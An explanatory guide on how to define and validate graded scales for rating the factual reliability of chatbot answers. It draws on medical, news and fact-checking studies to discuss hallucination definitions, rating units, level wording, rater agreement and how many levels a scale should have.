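# Validating graded scales for the factual reliability of chatbot answers

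## What does it mean to validate a factual reliability scale?

A factual reliability scale is a set of ordered grades for chatbot answers. The top grade goes to answers whose statements are all true, the bottom grade to answers that are wrong or invented, and the grades between them to answers that mix truth and error. A person, or sometimes another language model, checks an answer and picks a grade. Validating the scale means gathering evidence that the grades track whether answers are true, rather than how fluent, confident or long they are.

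Suppose someone asks a chatbot what schistosomiasis is, and it answers: "Parasitic worms cause the disease. The German physician Theodor Bilharz discovered the worm in Cairo in 1861. Doctors usually treat the disease with the drug praziquantel." Only the year is wrong. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a set of Arabic test questions for chatbots, gives the correct year as 1851.

A grader who can write only "correct" or "incorrect" has no good option here. Marking the answer "incorrect" groups it with one that names a virus as the cause and credits an invented doctor, while marking it "correct" groups it with answers that contain no error. Published grading rules treat such answers in opposite ways. The judging instructions in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) give a score of 1 only to complete and accurate answers, and 0 to partly correct answers and refusals.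 Under the rules of Alansari and Luqman, the Bilharz answer would count as "no hallucination" because its main point is right, and the annotator would record the false year separately. If the user had asked when Bilharz discovered the worm, the same answer would count as a hallucination.

### Truth, and three things that resemble it

Factual reliability is the degree to which the claims in a chatbot's answer are true. A claim is a single statement that someone can check on its own. The schistosomiasis answer contains about six claims, five of them true: that parasitic worms cause the disease, that Bilharz discovered the worm, that he was a German physician, that he made the discovery in Cairo, that he made it in 1861, and that praziquantel is the usual treatment.

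Faithfulness is agreement with a particular document, such as an article that the user pasted in or the chatbot retrieved. A faithful answer can still be false, because the document may be wrong or out of date. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union produced from a large test of news answers, includes an example. In an answer about what NATO does, Microsoft's Copilot said the alliance had 30 members and did not count Sweden among them. The answer accurately cited a 2023 story by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the membership to 32.

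A claim can also fail a check against a source and still be true. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 606 claims that an automatic checker had rejected after comparing them with European cardiology guidelines. Of these, 284 did contradict the guidelines. Another 235 were consistent with them, so the checker was wrong. A further 50 were correct according to an outside source, and nothing in the guidelines directly contradicted them. Strictly speaking, even the 284 are failures of faithfulness. They are false only if the guidelines are correct and up to date, which is probably true in cardiology but remains an assumption.

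Completeness is also separate from factual reliability. *FactCorrector* (2026) treats an answer *y* as a set of *n* claims, of which a knowledge source supports *S(y)*. Factual precision is *S(y)/n*, and factual recall is the smaller of *S(y)/K* and 1, where *K* is a chosen target number of supported claims. The schistosomiasis answer has a precision of 5/6, or about 0.83, and its recall is 0.5 with a target of ten claims. With the same target, the one-claim answer "parasitic worms cause it" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. *FActScore* (2023), an influential method for scoring long answers claim by claim, measures only precision, and its paper acknowledges that a model can raise its score by abstaining too often or writing fewer facts. Factual reliability also concerns precision rather than recall, so a short true answer is reliable even if it helps little.

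Factual reliability can't always be cleanly separated from completeness, though. Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, repeats an example from basketball reporting. A text credits one player with leading the Grizzlies and adds that Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team, and most readers would assume he played for the Grizzlies. Reiter would call this a hallucination although every word is true. One way to handle it within the definition above is to count "Thomas played for the Grizzlies" as an implied claim. Raters then need a rule for which implied claims to count.

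Perceived reliability is how accurate and trustworthy an answer seems to its reader, whether or not it is true. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the capital of Australia. People may prefer a confident sentence about Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the bare and correct "Canberra". They also trained seven models in the standard way to produce answers that judges prefer. The rate of factual errors rose in five models, for instance from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B, and fell in the other two. This gives some indirect support to the concern that preferred answers can be less accurate, but the results were mixed and a language model did the fact-checking.

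Perceived reliability is worth measuring for its own sake. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) built a ten-item questionnaire to measure it. They acknowledge that they established no ground truth for any answer and that nobody has yet compared the questionnaire's scores with an objective measure of error.

### Why "hallucination" is a poor name for the property

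Most research on false chatbot answers uses the word "hallucination", which has no settled definition. Researchers also disagree about where the term came from. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, trace it to a 2017 task of turning data into text.

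The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gave the standard meaning of "hallucination" as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which is mostly about faithfulness. But chatbots often answer without a source document, and the word came to be used more for false claims about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, refers to "plausible yet nonfactual content". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also uses the term for plausible falsehoods, but notes a common rival definition, text that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. Norman and colleagues include any unhedged statement that an expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified, so a true sentence without an adequate source can count as a hallucination. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan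 and Dutta (2024) collected definitions from fourteen databases and found no consistent use of the term.

These differences change how answers are labeled. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose to reconcile the two by requiring evaluators to state a "reference world", the body of facts used to judge claims, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. This usefully makes the disagreement visible, but someone still has to choose the reference world, which for factual reliability is the actual world at the time of the answer.

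Their definition also shows how a binary label arises. Each claim can be true, false or unknown, but the whole output counts as a hallucination if even one claim is false. The Bilharz answer and a complete fabrication therefore get the same label.

Almost all the academic work that Reiter sees treats hallucination as either present or absent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten general chatbot benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and found that nine grade answers strictly as right or wrong. This is probably for practical reasons, since a yes-or-no label is easy to turn into an error rate and is all that some training methods need. Such a label also leaves out little when an answer states only one fact. Alansari and Luqman told their models to answer briefly, and GPT-5 averaged about eight words. Right answers with a false detail attached were rare, and they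 tended to be more common in models that wrote more. The comparison covers only a handful of models, but it fits the expectation that a binary label leaves out more as answers get longer.

The label also ignores how severe an error is. In Reiter's example of a medical consultation summary, wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting could change the treatment, but wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not. The label rewards guessing as well. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score 0 and a right answer scores 1, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so a model never does worse by guessing.

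*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) graded hallucinations as mild, moderate or alarming, ranging from doubtful details attached to correct information to complete fabrication. But one author assigned all the grades, so we can't tell whether a second reader would have chosen the same ones.

### What gets a grade, and what the grade's number means

The rating unit is the piece of text that receives one grade: a claim, a sentence, a whole answer or a conversation. The choice of unit changes the result. For example, 83% of the six claims about schistosomiasis are true and 67% of the three sentences are free of error, while the answer as a whole can only pass or fail. Sentences are an awkward compromise because one sentence often contains both true and false claims. *FActScore* reports that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

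Grading the whole answer is closer to what a reader receives, but *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) warns that in a long text, a general match with the topic can hide a local error. Its scoring also shows why results for different units of text cannot be compared. An "uncertain" verdict scores 0.25 for a whole answer, because a hedged answer still conveys something, and 0 for a single claim.

Graded levels usually form an ordinal scale, meaning that the levels have an order but not necessarily equal distances between them. For example, on a scale of accurate, mixed and wrong, one chatbot might get "mixed" twice while another gets "accurate" once and "wrong" once. If the levels are numbered 2, 1 and 0, both chatbots average 1. If they are numbered 3, 1 and 0, which preserves the order, the second chatbot averages 1.5 and the first still averages 1. An average of grades therefore depends on a choice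 of spacing that the levels do not justify.

### Perfect agreement on a wrong grade

Rating consistency is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same answer agree. Statisticians call this "reliability", which is easy to confuse with factual reliability. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a grade as a measure of factual reliability.

Copilot's NATO answer illustrates the difference. If two raters checked the number of members against the CBC story that the answer cites, both would find 30 and give the top grade. They would agree perfectly, but both would be wrong. Adding a hundred raters with the same instructions and article would only add to the agreement. No coefficient of agreement can detect this error, because the fault is in the reference that all the raters use.

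Questionnaires have the same limitation. Müller and colleagues had 193 people fill in theirs, for 386 chatbot evaluations in all, and obtained a Cronbach's alpha of .87. Alpha is high when scores on a questionnaire's items rise and fall together, so this result is good evidence that the ten items form a coherent measure of something. It cannot show that they measure truth, and the developers do not claim that it does.

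Consistency between raters is still necessary. If one rater calls an answer accurate and another calls the same answer mostly false, at least one of them is wrong, and a scale that produces many such pairs cannot be measuring factual reliability well.

### The order of work

Validation goes best in a fixed order, because each step depends on the ones before it:

1. Define the property, including which facts count as the reference, as of what date, and what the scale leaves out.
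2. Write the levels, with a rule and examples that tell a rater when each grade applies.
3. Obtain ground truth, by having qualified people check and grade a sample of answers.
4. Measure agreement between raters who work independently.
5. Test validity, by finding out whether the grades follow the truth of the claims or something else, such as length.
6. Fix the permitted use, by stating which conclusions the evidence supports.

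Developers often struggle to define what they are measuring, or stop before showing that their scores measure it. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the score measured what it was meant to. While building a set of 64 questions on medicine and voting procedures, Norman and colleagues learned "the hard way" that experts have to take part from the beginning, and that error measures lack validity when experts join late.

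Specifying how the scores will be used comes last because validity is a property of that use, not of the form that raters fill in. Bean and colleagues define validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for a particular claim. Grades from the cardiology guidelines can support the claim that a chatbot follows those guidelines, but not a claim about its answers on nutrition, even though the form would look the same. Similarly, evidence that average grades are valid does not show that the grade for a single answer is. A newsroom that compares two chatbots over 500 answers can tolerate a fair number of random grading mistakes, since many of them cancel out. When a patient reads one answer about a drug dose, with one grade beside it, there are no other grades to offset a mistake.

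## How should each level be defined?

Level descriptions are the rules and examples that raters use to decide when each grade applies. Writing them takes four decisions, which are easiest to make in this order: which piece of text to grade, how many properties to grade, what makes one answer worse than another, and how to give one grade to text that mixes true and false claims.

### The text and the property

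A scale meant to inform readers can sensibly rate whole answers, but raters still have to check each claim, and it's easy to confuse claims with answers when adding up the results. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM with questions about 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok. The annotator graded each hallucination separately and found about 36 in 12 of the 40 answers. Half were moderate and 14% alarming. The paper then reports that 64% of the faulty answers had moderate or alarming errors, but that figure is the share of hallucinations at those two levels. The five alarming hallucinations could have been in five different answers or in two.

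A scale can also cover one property or several. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues, 2023), 33 physicians wrote questions from their own specialties and graded ChatGPT's answers on separate scales for accuracy and completeness. The accuracy grades were 6 for "completely correct", 5 for "nearly all correct", 4 for "more correct than incorrect", 3 for a roughly equal mixture, 2 for "more incorrect than correct" and 1 for "completely incorrect". The completeness grades were 3 for an answer that covered everything and added useful context, 2 for one with the minimum needed, and 1 for one with significant gaps.

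Separate scales for accuracy and completeness make sense here, because the two were only modestly correlated (0.4, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But raters don't always keep them separate. One physician asked which oral antibiotics can treat MRSA, a drug-resistant infection. ChatGPT listed seven drugs, including two that doctors give by injection, and left out one of the most important oral ones. With five of the seven drugs right, the answer was "more correct than incorrect", which is a 4 for accuracy. The physician gave it a 3, and the explanation mentions both the injected drugs and the missing one. The answer also got the lowest grade for completeness, so the omission may have lowered both scores.

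The physicians gave no completeness grade to answers that scored 1 for accuracy. This is reasonable, but the average for completeness therefore leaves out the worst answers, 15 of the 180 in the main set.

A grade that combines several qualities is hard to assign when an answer is good in one and poor in another. The Global Quality Score, a five-point form that health researchers also use for chatbot answers, combines the flow of the text, its coverage and its usefulness to patients at every level, so no level fits a well-organized answer that leaves out half the facts.

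### Share, importance or harm

An answer could be worse because more of its claims are false, because its false claims matter more, or because believing them could hurt someone.

Goodman and colleagues define most of their accuracy grades by how much of the answer is correct. A common five-point version does the same, running from 5 ("completely correct") through 4 ("more correct items than incorrect items") and 3 (an equal balance) down to 1 ("completely incorrect"). It has no grade for "nearly all correct", so an answer with six of ten items right gets the same 4 as one with nine right. An answer with an odd number of items can't be equally balanced, so strictly speaking it can't get a 3.

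In practice, raters seem to care more about whether the chatbot answers the question correctly than about how much of its response is accurate. A physician asked ChatGPT for the stage of a melanoma 1.2 mm deep, without ulceration or spread to the lymph nodes. ChatGPT repeated these details correctly but said the stage was IA. The correct stage is IB, the next one up, and the answer scored 1, "completely incorrect".

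The opposite happened with a question about whether a patient with a 2 cm thyroid tumor needed radioactive iodine. ChatGPT correctly said no, but added that two medical associations recommend offering the treatment for tumors larger than 1 cm, which would include this one. The two statements conflict, yet the answer scored 6, "completely correct". Both grades make more sense if the physicians were grading the direct answer than if they were estimating what share of the text was true.

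The choice may matter less for averages. In *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, emergency physicians estimated what percentage of each answer was accurate and also counted its major and minor errors. The two methods ranked the ten medical conditions in nearly the same order. This is some evidence that a researcher comparing topics could use either, though the methods may still disagree on a single answer.

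### The illustrative scale

The illustrative scale below has five levels, plus a code for no answer. It grades the whole answer on factual reliability alone, and the importance of errors counts more than their number. The examples all answer the question "What causes schistosomiasis, and how do people catch it?"

| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All checkable claims are supported | "Parasitic worms cause it. People catch it when larvae in fresh water enter through the skin." |
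| 3 | The direct answer is right, with only minor errors | The answer above, plus "Theodor Bilharz discovered the worm in 1861." (It was 1851.) |
| 2 | The direct answer is right, but a supporting claim is materially wrong | The answer for grade 4, plus "Only lakes carry the larvae, so rivers are safe." |
| 1 | The direct answer is partly wrong | "Parasitic worms cause it, and people catch it from mosquito bites." |
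| 0 | The direct answer is wrong or invented | "A virus causes it, and people catch it from mosquito bites." |
| N | There is no answer | "I don't know", or a refusal |

The direct answer is the claim, or set of claims, that responds to the question. Everything else is supporting material, including advice that nobody asked for. An error in the supporting material is *material* if correcting it would change how the person who asked would understand or use the answer, and *minor* if it wouldn't. In an answer about how to avoid schistosomiasis, dating Bilharz's discovery of the worm ten years too late is a minor error, because the correction doesn't affect how to avoid the disease. An error that leads the reader to think rivers are free of the larvae is material, because someone who learns otherwise will stop swimming in them. An error can be material without being dangerous, such as the wrong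 oven temperature in a cake recipe.

Raters check the direct answer first and grade the rest only if the direct answer is right. A grade of 2 or more therefore means the direct answer is right. If the grade depends on a claim that a rater can't confirm or refute, the answer should stay ungraded until someone can.

### Turning ten claims into one grade

The earlier answer about schistosomiasis made six claims, and all were true except the year of Bilharz's discovery. Suppose it also made four more true claims (that the disease is also known as bilharzia, that snails release the worm's larvae, that the adult worms live in blood vessels, and that most infected people live in Africa). Nine of its ten claims would then be true, so a rule based on the share of true claims would score it at 90%.

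Suppose 90% of the claims in an answer about schistosomiasis are correct, but the year it gives for Bilharz's discovery of the worm is wrong. The answer gets a 3 on the illustrative scale if the user asked what schistosomiasis is, because the wrong year is then trivial, but a 0 if the user asked when Bilharz discovered the worm.

A stricter rule is to fail any answer that contains an error. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes HalluTruthQA, a set of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers labelled under such a rule. Annotators labelled an answer as hallucinated if it had one wrong date, quotation or citation, even if its main conclusion was right. The table compares the three rules on four answers of ten claims each.

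| Question and error | Share of claims true | Fail for any error | Illustrative scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about the disease, wrong year | 90% | Fail | 3 |
| Asked about the disease, "rivers are safe" | 90% | Fail | 2 |
| Asked for the year, wrong year | 90% | Fail | 0 |
| Asked about the disease, five minor details wrong | 50% | Fail | 3 |

The last row shows a weakness of the illustrative scale. An answer with five minor errors is less reliable than an answer with one, but both get the same grade. Lowering the grade after some number of minor errors would help, but any cutoff would be arbitrary, and long answers would be more likely to reach it. It's probably better to write the number of errors next to the grade.

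Another problem with shares is that false claims often come in groups. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied a system that answers questions about scientific papers. When asked about "BVI noise", the system read "BVI" as "boundary value problem" instead of "blade vortex interaction", a source of helicopter noise, and explained the wrong physics. A count of false claims would treat this misreading as several errors, and the total would depend on the length of the explanation. On the illustrative scale, the direct answer is wrong regardless of length.

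The schema is a checklist of 20 error patterns in seven categories, built from 68 questions and answers. It separates completely incorrect answers from partially incorrect ones, and divides the second group into kinds such as wrong details, misread sources and self-contradiction. One answer can have several error patterns. The checklist is more informative than a grade for someone who wants to repair the system, but it has no rule for deciding which of two faulty answers is worse.

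### Levels that mix properties

*The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the three grades in the TikTok test. In the original definitions, a mild hallucination has only a superficial impact, a moderate one introduces facts that are fictitious or irrelevant, and an alarming one is radically unlike the topic of the prompt. The criterion changes at each level, from impact for mild, to invention or relevance for moderate, to relevance alone for alarming.

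In one of their examples, a model answering a prompt about the engineering of the Eiffel Tower wrote that the tower opened in 1889 for the centenary of the "European Civil War", when it was the centenary of the French Revolution. They labeled this error alarming. In another, a model confirmed a false rumor that cell phone numbers were about to become public and invented a policy to explain it, which they labeled moderate. The illustrative scale would probably reverse this order, giving the first answer a 3 and the second a 0.

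They also treat wrong numbers and wrongly expanded acronyms as generally mild errors. But the kind of error is a poor guide to how much it matters, since a wrong number can be a page reference or a drug dose.

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* has improved definitions that leave out straying from the topic. However, its middle level is for claims that are clearly false but seem plausible. How plausible a claim seems is part of perceived reliability, so two equally false claims could get different grades because one sounds more plausible.

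Harm is the most tempting criterion to mix with accuracy, especially in medicine. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* grades answers on a scale where 0 means inaccurate or missing key information, and −1 means completely inaccurate, potentially harmful or misleading. Counting both grades as incorrect, 17.3% of the human experts' answers were incorrect, compared with 5.4% of the chatbots' answers. The experts may have made more false statements, or they may have written less and left more out. These explanations would lead to very different conclusions about the experts, but the grades can't distinguish between them.

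Mixing harm with falsity also breaks the order of the levels. Suppose one chatbot invents a year for Bilharz's discovery, which is false but harmless. Another tells someone with a stomach ulcer that ibuprofen relieves headaches, which is true but dangerous because the answer doesn't mention that ibuprofen can make ulcers bleed. If the bottom level includes "potentially harmful" answers, the true answer may get the same grade as the false one, or a lower one. A lower grade then no longer means a less true answer, so comparing the grades with the truth of the claims can't show whether the scale works.

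*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* assessed 44 answers about a wrist injury. Eight contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, but none met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. The sample is small and covers only one injury, but it's enough to show that an answer can be inaccurate or misleading without being potentially harmful. Martin-Boyle and colleagues similarly removed "misleading" from their list of errors because it is a consequence that many kinds of error can have.

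Harm is better graded separately, to keep risk out of the judgment of truth. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to record the type of each error and then its clinical risk, from 0 for no harm or impact to 5 for an error that could cause severe harm or death. But risk is hard to grade too. Seven clinicians reviewed 20 case reports, and their agreement on risk was only 0.347 on an index of overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

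Part of the difficulty may be that the wording of the levels combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be, and an error can rate high on one and low on the other. Level 4 is a "high probability of harmful decisions", and level 5 is an error that "could cause severe harm/death". An error with a tiny chance of killing someone seems to fit level 5, while one that will almost certainly lead to a lesser injury fits level 4.

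### Refusals and hedged errors

A chatbot that answers "I don't know" has made no false claim about the subject. A 4 would reward the chatbot for not answering, and a 0 would treat the refusal like an invention, so the illustrative scale has a separate code, N. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit with only two refusals among 250 health questions, so how the researchers coded them hardly mattered. For a more cautious chatbot it could matter a lot. If one chatbot answers 50 of 100 questions and gets a 4 on 40 of them, while another answers all 100 and gets a 4 on 70, the first is better per answer (80% against 70%) but much worse per question (40% against 70%), so readers need to see both figures.

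Some replies look like refusals but aren't. If someone asks when Saudi Arabia gained independence from colonial rule, the right reply is that it was never a colony, which is a checkable claim and should get a 4. In an example from Alansari and colleagues, a model is asked when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University and answers 1945. He did graduate in 1945, but from the University of Damascus. The answer accepts a false premise, so it would get a 0 even though the year is right. A chatbot that says it can't give medical advice and then gives some has answered, and should get a grade.

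For their HalluScore questions, Alansari and Luqman call a wrong answer an error but not a hallucination if the chatbot presents it as uncertain rather than as fact, as in "It may have been 1861, but I'm not sure". They don't count "I don't know" as a hallucination either, but they do count "Many people believe it was 1861" as one.

This is a defensible way to define hallucination, since a warning gives the reader a reason to check, but it's a poor way to define factual reliability. A model could get a hallucination rate of zero by refusing every question, or by adding "I'm not sure" to every wrong answer. On the illustrative scale, the rater ignores the hedge, checks the claim, and gives "It may have been 1861" a 0. The rater can record the hedge in a separate mark, for studies of whether chatbots sound uncertain at the right times. The exception is uncertainty that belongs to the subject,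 as in "Historians disagree about the date", which is a claim about historians that a rater can check like any other.

The HalluScore rule seems easy to apply. Alansari and colleagues report that two annotators had a kappa between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of the 17 models. Kappa measures agreement beyond that expected by chance, and 1 is perfect. But the task was fairly easy because the answers were mostly short, each question had a verified reference answer, and the developers had already removed ambiguous questions. The HalluTruthQA rule gives the opposite label to a right answer with a false date attached, and its annotators reached 0.92. Raters can evidently learn either rule, so high agreement is no reason to prefer one.

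### Hard cases

Some answers used to be true, such as Copilot's figure of 30 NATO members. If the question is about the present, simply answering "30" is wrong and gets a 0. "NATO had 30 members in early 2023, but this may have changed" is true, so it would get a 4 for factual reliability, even if it doesn't help much. Goodman and colleagues mostly avoided the issue by asking for questions with clear, uncontroversial answers that hadn't changed since the start of 2021. This made the grading cleaner but left out a common kind of chatbot error.

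Missing caveats are harder to grade because the fault is in what the chatbot left out. *Conversational artificial intelligence compared with orthodontic reference standards for orthodontic information*, a review of research on chatbots' dental advice, found that openly dangerous recommendations were uncommon. It described omitted warnings, overgeneralization and confident phrasing as greater concerns. A workable rule is to judge each claim by the scope its wording gives it. "Clear aligners can straighten teeth" is true, but "Clear aligners work for everyone" is false because it omits the caveat that some cases need other treatment. If a claim is true without the caveat, the omission belongs on a completeness scale or a harm scale.

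An answer that cites an invented source for a true claim gets a 2, or less if the user asked for sources. A citation is itself a claim that a document exists and supports the statement. Inventing one is a material error because a reader who tries to check the statement will look for something that doesn't exist. A wrong page number in a real source is a minor error.

This rule has a drawback when every answer comes with a list of references. According to BMJ Group, none of the five chatbots in its audit gave a fully accurate list. If most lists contain an invented source, few answers can get more than a 2, and readers will learn little from the grades about the medical content. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains that the auditors graded the answers and the citations separately. This is the better choice for such a test.

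Raters also tend to miss invented citations unless told to look for them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that when ten scientists judged answers about their own papers, only one noticed invented citation details without help. Eight found such errors when a checklist asked about them. Ordinary raters would probably do no better than these experts, so the level description should tell raters to open every source.

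Contested questions may have no direct answer that a rater can mark as right. Alansari and Luqman removed questions of opinion and questions on which reliable sources conflict. They also dropped law as a subject because the right answer depends on the country. These exclusions are sensible for a test, but results on the remaining questions don't show that the scale works on contested ones.

If contested questions are kept, raters can grade what the answer says about the dispute. They can check "The senator called TikTok a danger", whereas "TikTok is a danger" presents an opinion as fact. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* found that this was one of the two main faults in chatbot answers for journalists, along with unsupported remarks about a document's purpose or audience. Neither fault fitted the error types of Rawte and colleagues, and the annotator had to put almost everything under "miscellaneous".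 On the illustrative scale, a disputed opinion that the chatbot states as fact counts as an unsupported claim. It lowers the grade to 2 if it materially supports the answer, and to 1 or 0 if it is the answer.

### Finding overlaps in a pilot

Two levels overlap when careful raters could defend either one for the same answer. *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a supplementary tool for pituitary adenomas* graded answers to 256 questions about a type of brain tumor, rating 68 "partially correct but usable" and 19 "a combination of correct and incorrect". Most partially correct answers are combinations of correct and incorrect, so only the word "usable" separates the two levels. The study counted the correct answers and the 68 usable ones as reliable, for a total of 211 (82.4%). If stricter raters had moved all 68 down one level, the figure would have been 55.9%.

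A pilot round can find such problems early. Two or more raters grade the same few dozen answers independently, and a table compares one rater's grades with another's. Suppose two raters agree on a 3 for six answers and a 2 for five, split between 3 and 2 on another nine, and rarely disagree about the other levels. They probably interpret "material" differently.

It helps if the raters also record which claim decided each grade. If they name the same claim but give different grades, the level description is unclear, and the disputed answer can be added to it as an example. If they name different claims, better wording for the levels won't help much. In an example from Kim and colleagues, three clinicians read the same chatbot summary of a patient's history and reacted to different errors. One objected that it left out stomach surgery from six years earlier, another that it ignored the timing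 of two doctor visits, and the third that it put findings at the wrong points in the timeline. They needed an agreed list of errors before they could usefully discuss how serious each one was.

Including raters with different backgrounds also helps. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues first compared their labels for errors, they had 49. The subject experts and the model's developer shared only 20, while 15 came only from the experts and 14 only from the developer. A team of only developers would have missed many of the distinctions that mattered to the experts.

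Adjacent levels can overlap even when a scale seems clearly defined. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between levels 4 and 5 of their scale may be small. Two physicians graded the same 44 answers on melanoma and immunotherapy. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.7 for accuracy and 0.5 for completeness. When they graded a newer model's answers to the same questions, the kappas fell to 0.4 and 0.01. Nearly all the new answers were good, which can lower kappa by itself. But the top grade for completeness also required information "beyond what was expected", which two physicians may well interpret differently.

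After changing a description, the raters should try it on new answers. They have already discussed the old ones and would probably agree about them even if the new wording were no better.

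## How many levels should a scale have?

Adding a level lets raters record a difference they would otherwise ignore, but it also gives them one more boundary to disagree about. With only two levels, a minor error can count the same as a made-up claim. On a scale from 0 to 100, raters can choose between 71 and 74, but they have no written rule for deciding which score an answer should get.

The benefit of extra levels shrinks quickly. Suppose the quality of answers is spread evenly from worst to best, the levels are equally wide, and raters never make mistakes. On a scale with *k* levels, the correlation between grades and true quality is then √(1 − 1/*k*²). This is 0.87 for two levels, 0.94 for three, 0.98 for five and almost exactly 1 for a hundred. Real answers aren't spread evenly, and if most are good, a scale needs more of its levels near the top. Still, a fairly short scale can keep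 most of the information. How much extra levels reduce consistency depends on the raters, so it has to be measured in experiments.

### Political statements on 3, 6 and 101 levels

*Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) compared three scales on 180 statements by politicians that professional fact-checkers had already judged. The American site PolitiFact supplied 120 statements, 20 for each of its six levels: "pants on fire", "false", "barely true", "half true", "mostly true" and "true". For example, it rated the claim that Florida "ranks first in the nation for access to free prekindergarten" as "mostly true". Fact-checkers at the Australian broadcaster ABC supplied the other 60, 20 for each of three levels.

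About 600 American crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, judged the statements. Each worker used only one scale: three levels, six levels, or a slider from 0 to 100. Workers had to cite a web page as evidence, using a search engine that hid the fact-checkers' sites. Ten workers judged each statement on each scale, for 5,400 judgments in all.

The workers agreed very little on any of the three scales. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.066 and 0.131. When Roitero and colleagues averaged the ten judgments of each statement, the averages followed the experts' verdicts about equally well on all three scales. The workers also gave "pants on fire" and "false" statements very similar scores on every scale.

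Only 25% of workers who started the task with the slider completed it, compared with 35% for the three-level scale and 33% for the six-level scale. About half quit whichever scale they used, so the difference came from failed quality checks, such as rating an obviously false statement above an obviously true one. Workers also favored a few of the slider's positions, and 23% of their scores were exactly 0, 50 or 100, compared with the 3% expected from random choices.

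Average scores from different scales correlated at only about 0.55 to 0.6 for the PolitiFact statements and 0.35 to 0.5 for the ABC ones. Roitero and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge the same statement differently on different scales, but most of the mismatch could be ordinary disagreement between workers. Each scale had different workers, and two groups of ten would have disagreed even on the same scale. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the consistency of an average from the consistency of single ratings. If alpha is 0.1, it predicts a correlation of roughly (10 × 0.1) / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or 0.53, between two such groups using the same scale.

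Averaging also hides the main weakness of a short scale. If ten workers use levels numbered 0, 1 and 2, their average can take 21 different values, while a single rater can give only three. The results are therefore weak evidence about chatbot studies in which one or two experts grade each answer.

### Merging the experts' levels

The crowd's average ratings distinguished the ends of PolitiFact's scale more reliably after Roitero and colleagues merged its six levels into fewer. With all six levels, the averages for "pants on fire" and "true" statements, the two ends of the scale, differed significantly in only four of six tests. When they merged the lower three levels into one and the upper three into another, the averages differed significantly in every test. With three merged levels, the top and bottom always differed significantly, but neighboring levels did so in only 8 of 24 tests.

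Part of the improvement is probably due to sample size. Each of the two merged groups had 60 statements instead of 20, which makes a difference of the same size easier to detect. Merging also made the question easier. The crowd could separate mostly true statements from mostly false ones, but this doesn't show it could place a statement more precisely.

*Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (Roitero et al., 2021), a follow-up on COVID-19, used 60 statements and only the six-level scale. Workers' ratings never differed significantly between neighboring expert levels. Workers again failed to separate "pants on fire" from "false", although every page included a description of each level. This time, merging the experts' levels into either three or two groups made the ratings differ significantly between all groups.

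They also tried merging the workers' grades. They tested all ten ways to group six ordered levels into three and all five ways to group them into two, and kept the groupings with the highest agreement among workers. Even then, workers agreed with each other only about as much as they had with six levels, and they agreed slightly less with the experts. Merging the workers' grades discarded some of the information in them, whereas merging the experts' levels had made the experts' grades easier for the crowd to match.

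Agreement among the workers was between 0.15 and 0.3 in this study, higher than in the first. The number of levels can't explain this, because the first study also included a six-level scale. The topic and the details of the task seem to have mattered more.

*The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2021) reused the original 180 statements with a five-level scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". Workers rated each statement's overall truthfulness and seven other qualities, such as correctness, precision and completeness. Alpha was only 0.02 to 0.08, but the average ratings of overall truthfulness matched the experts' ratings about as well as in the first study. Combining the seven qualities did not improve the match. The low alpha isn't good evidence against five levels, because the wording also changed and each worker had far more to rate.

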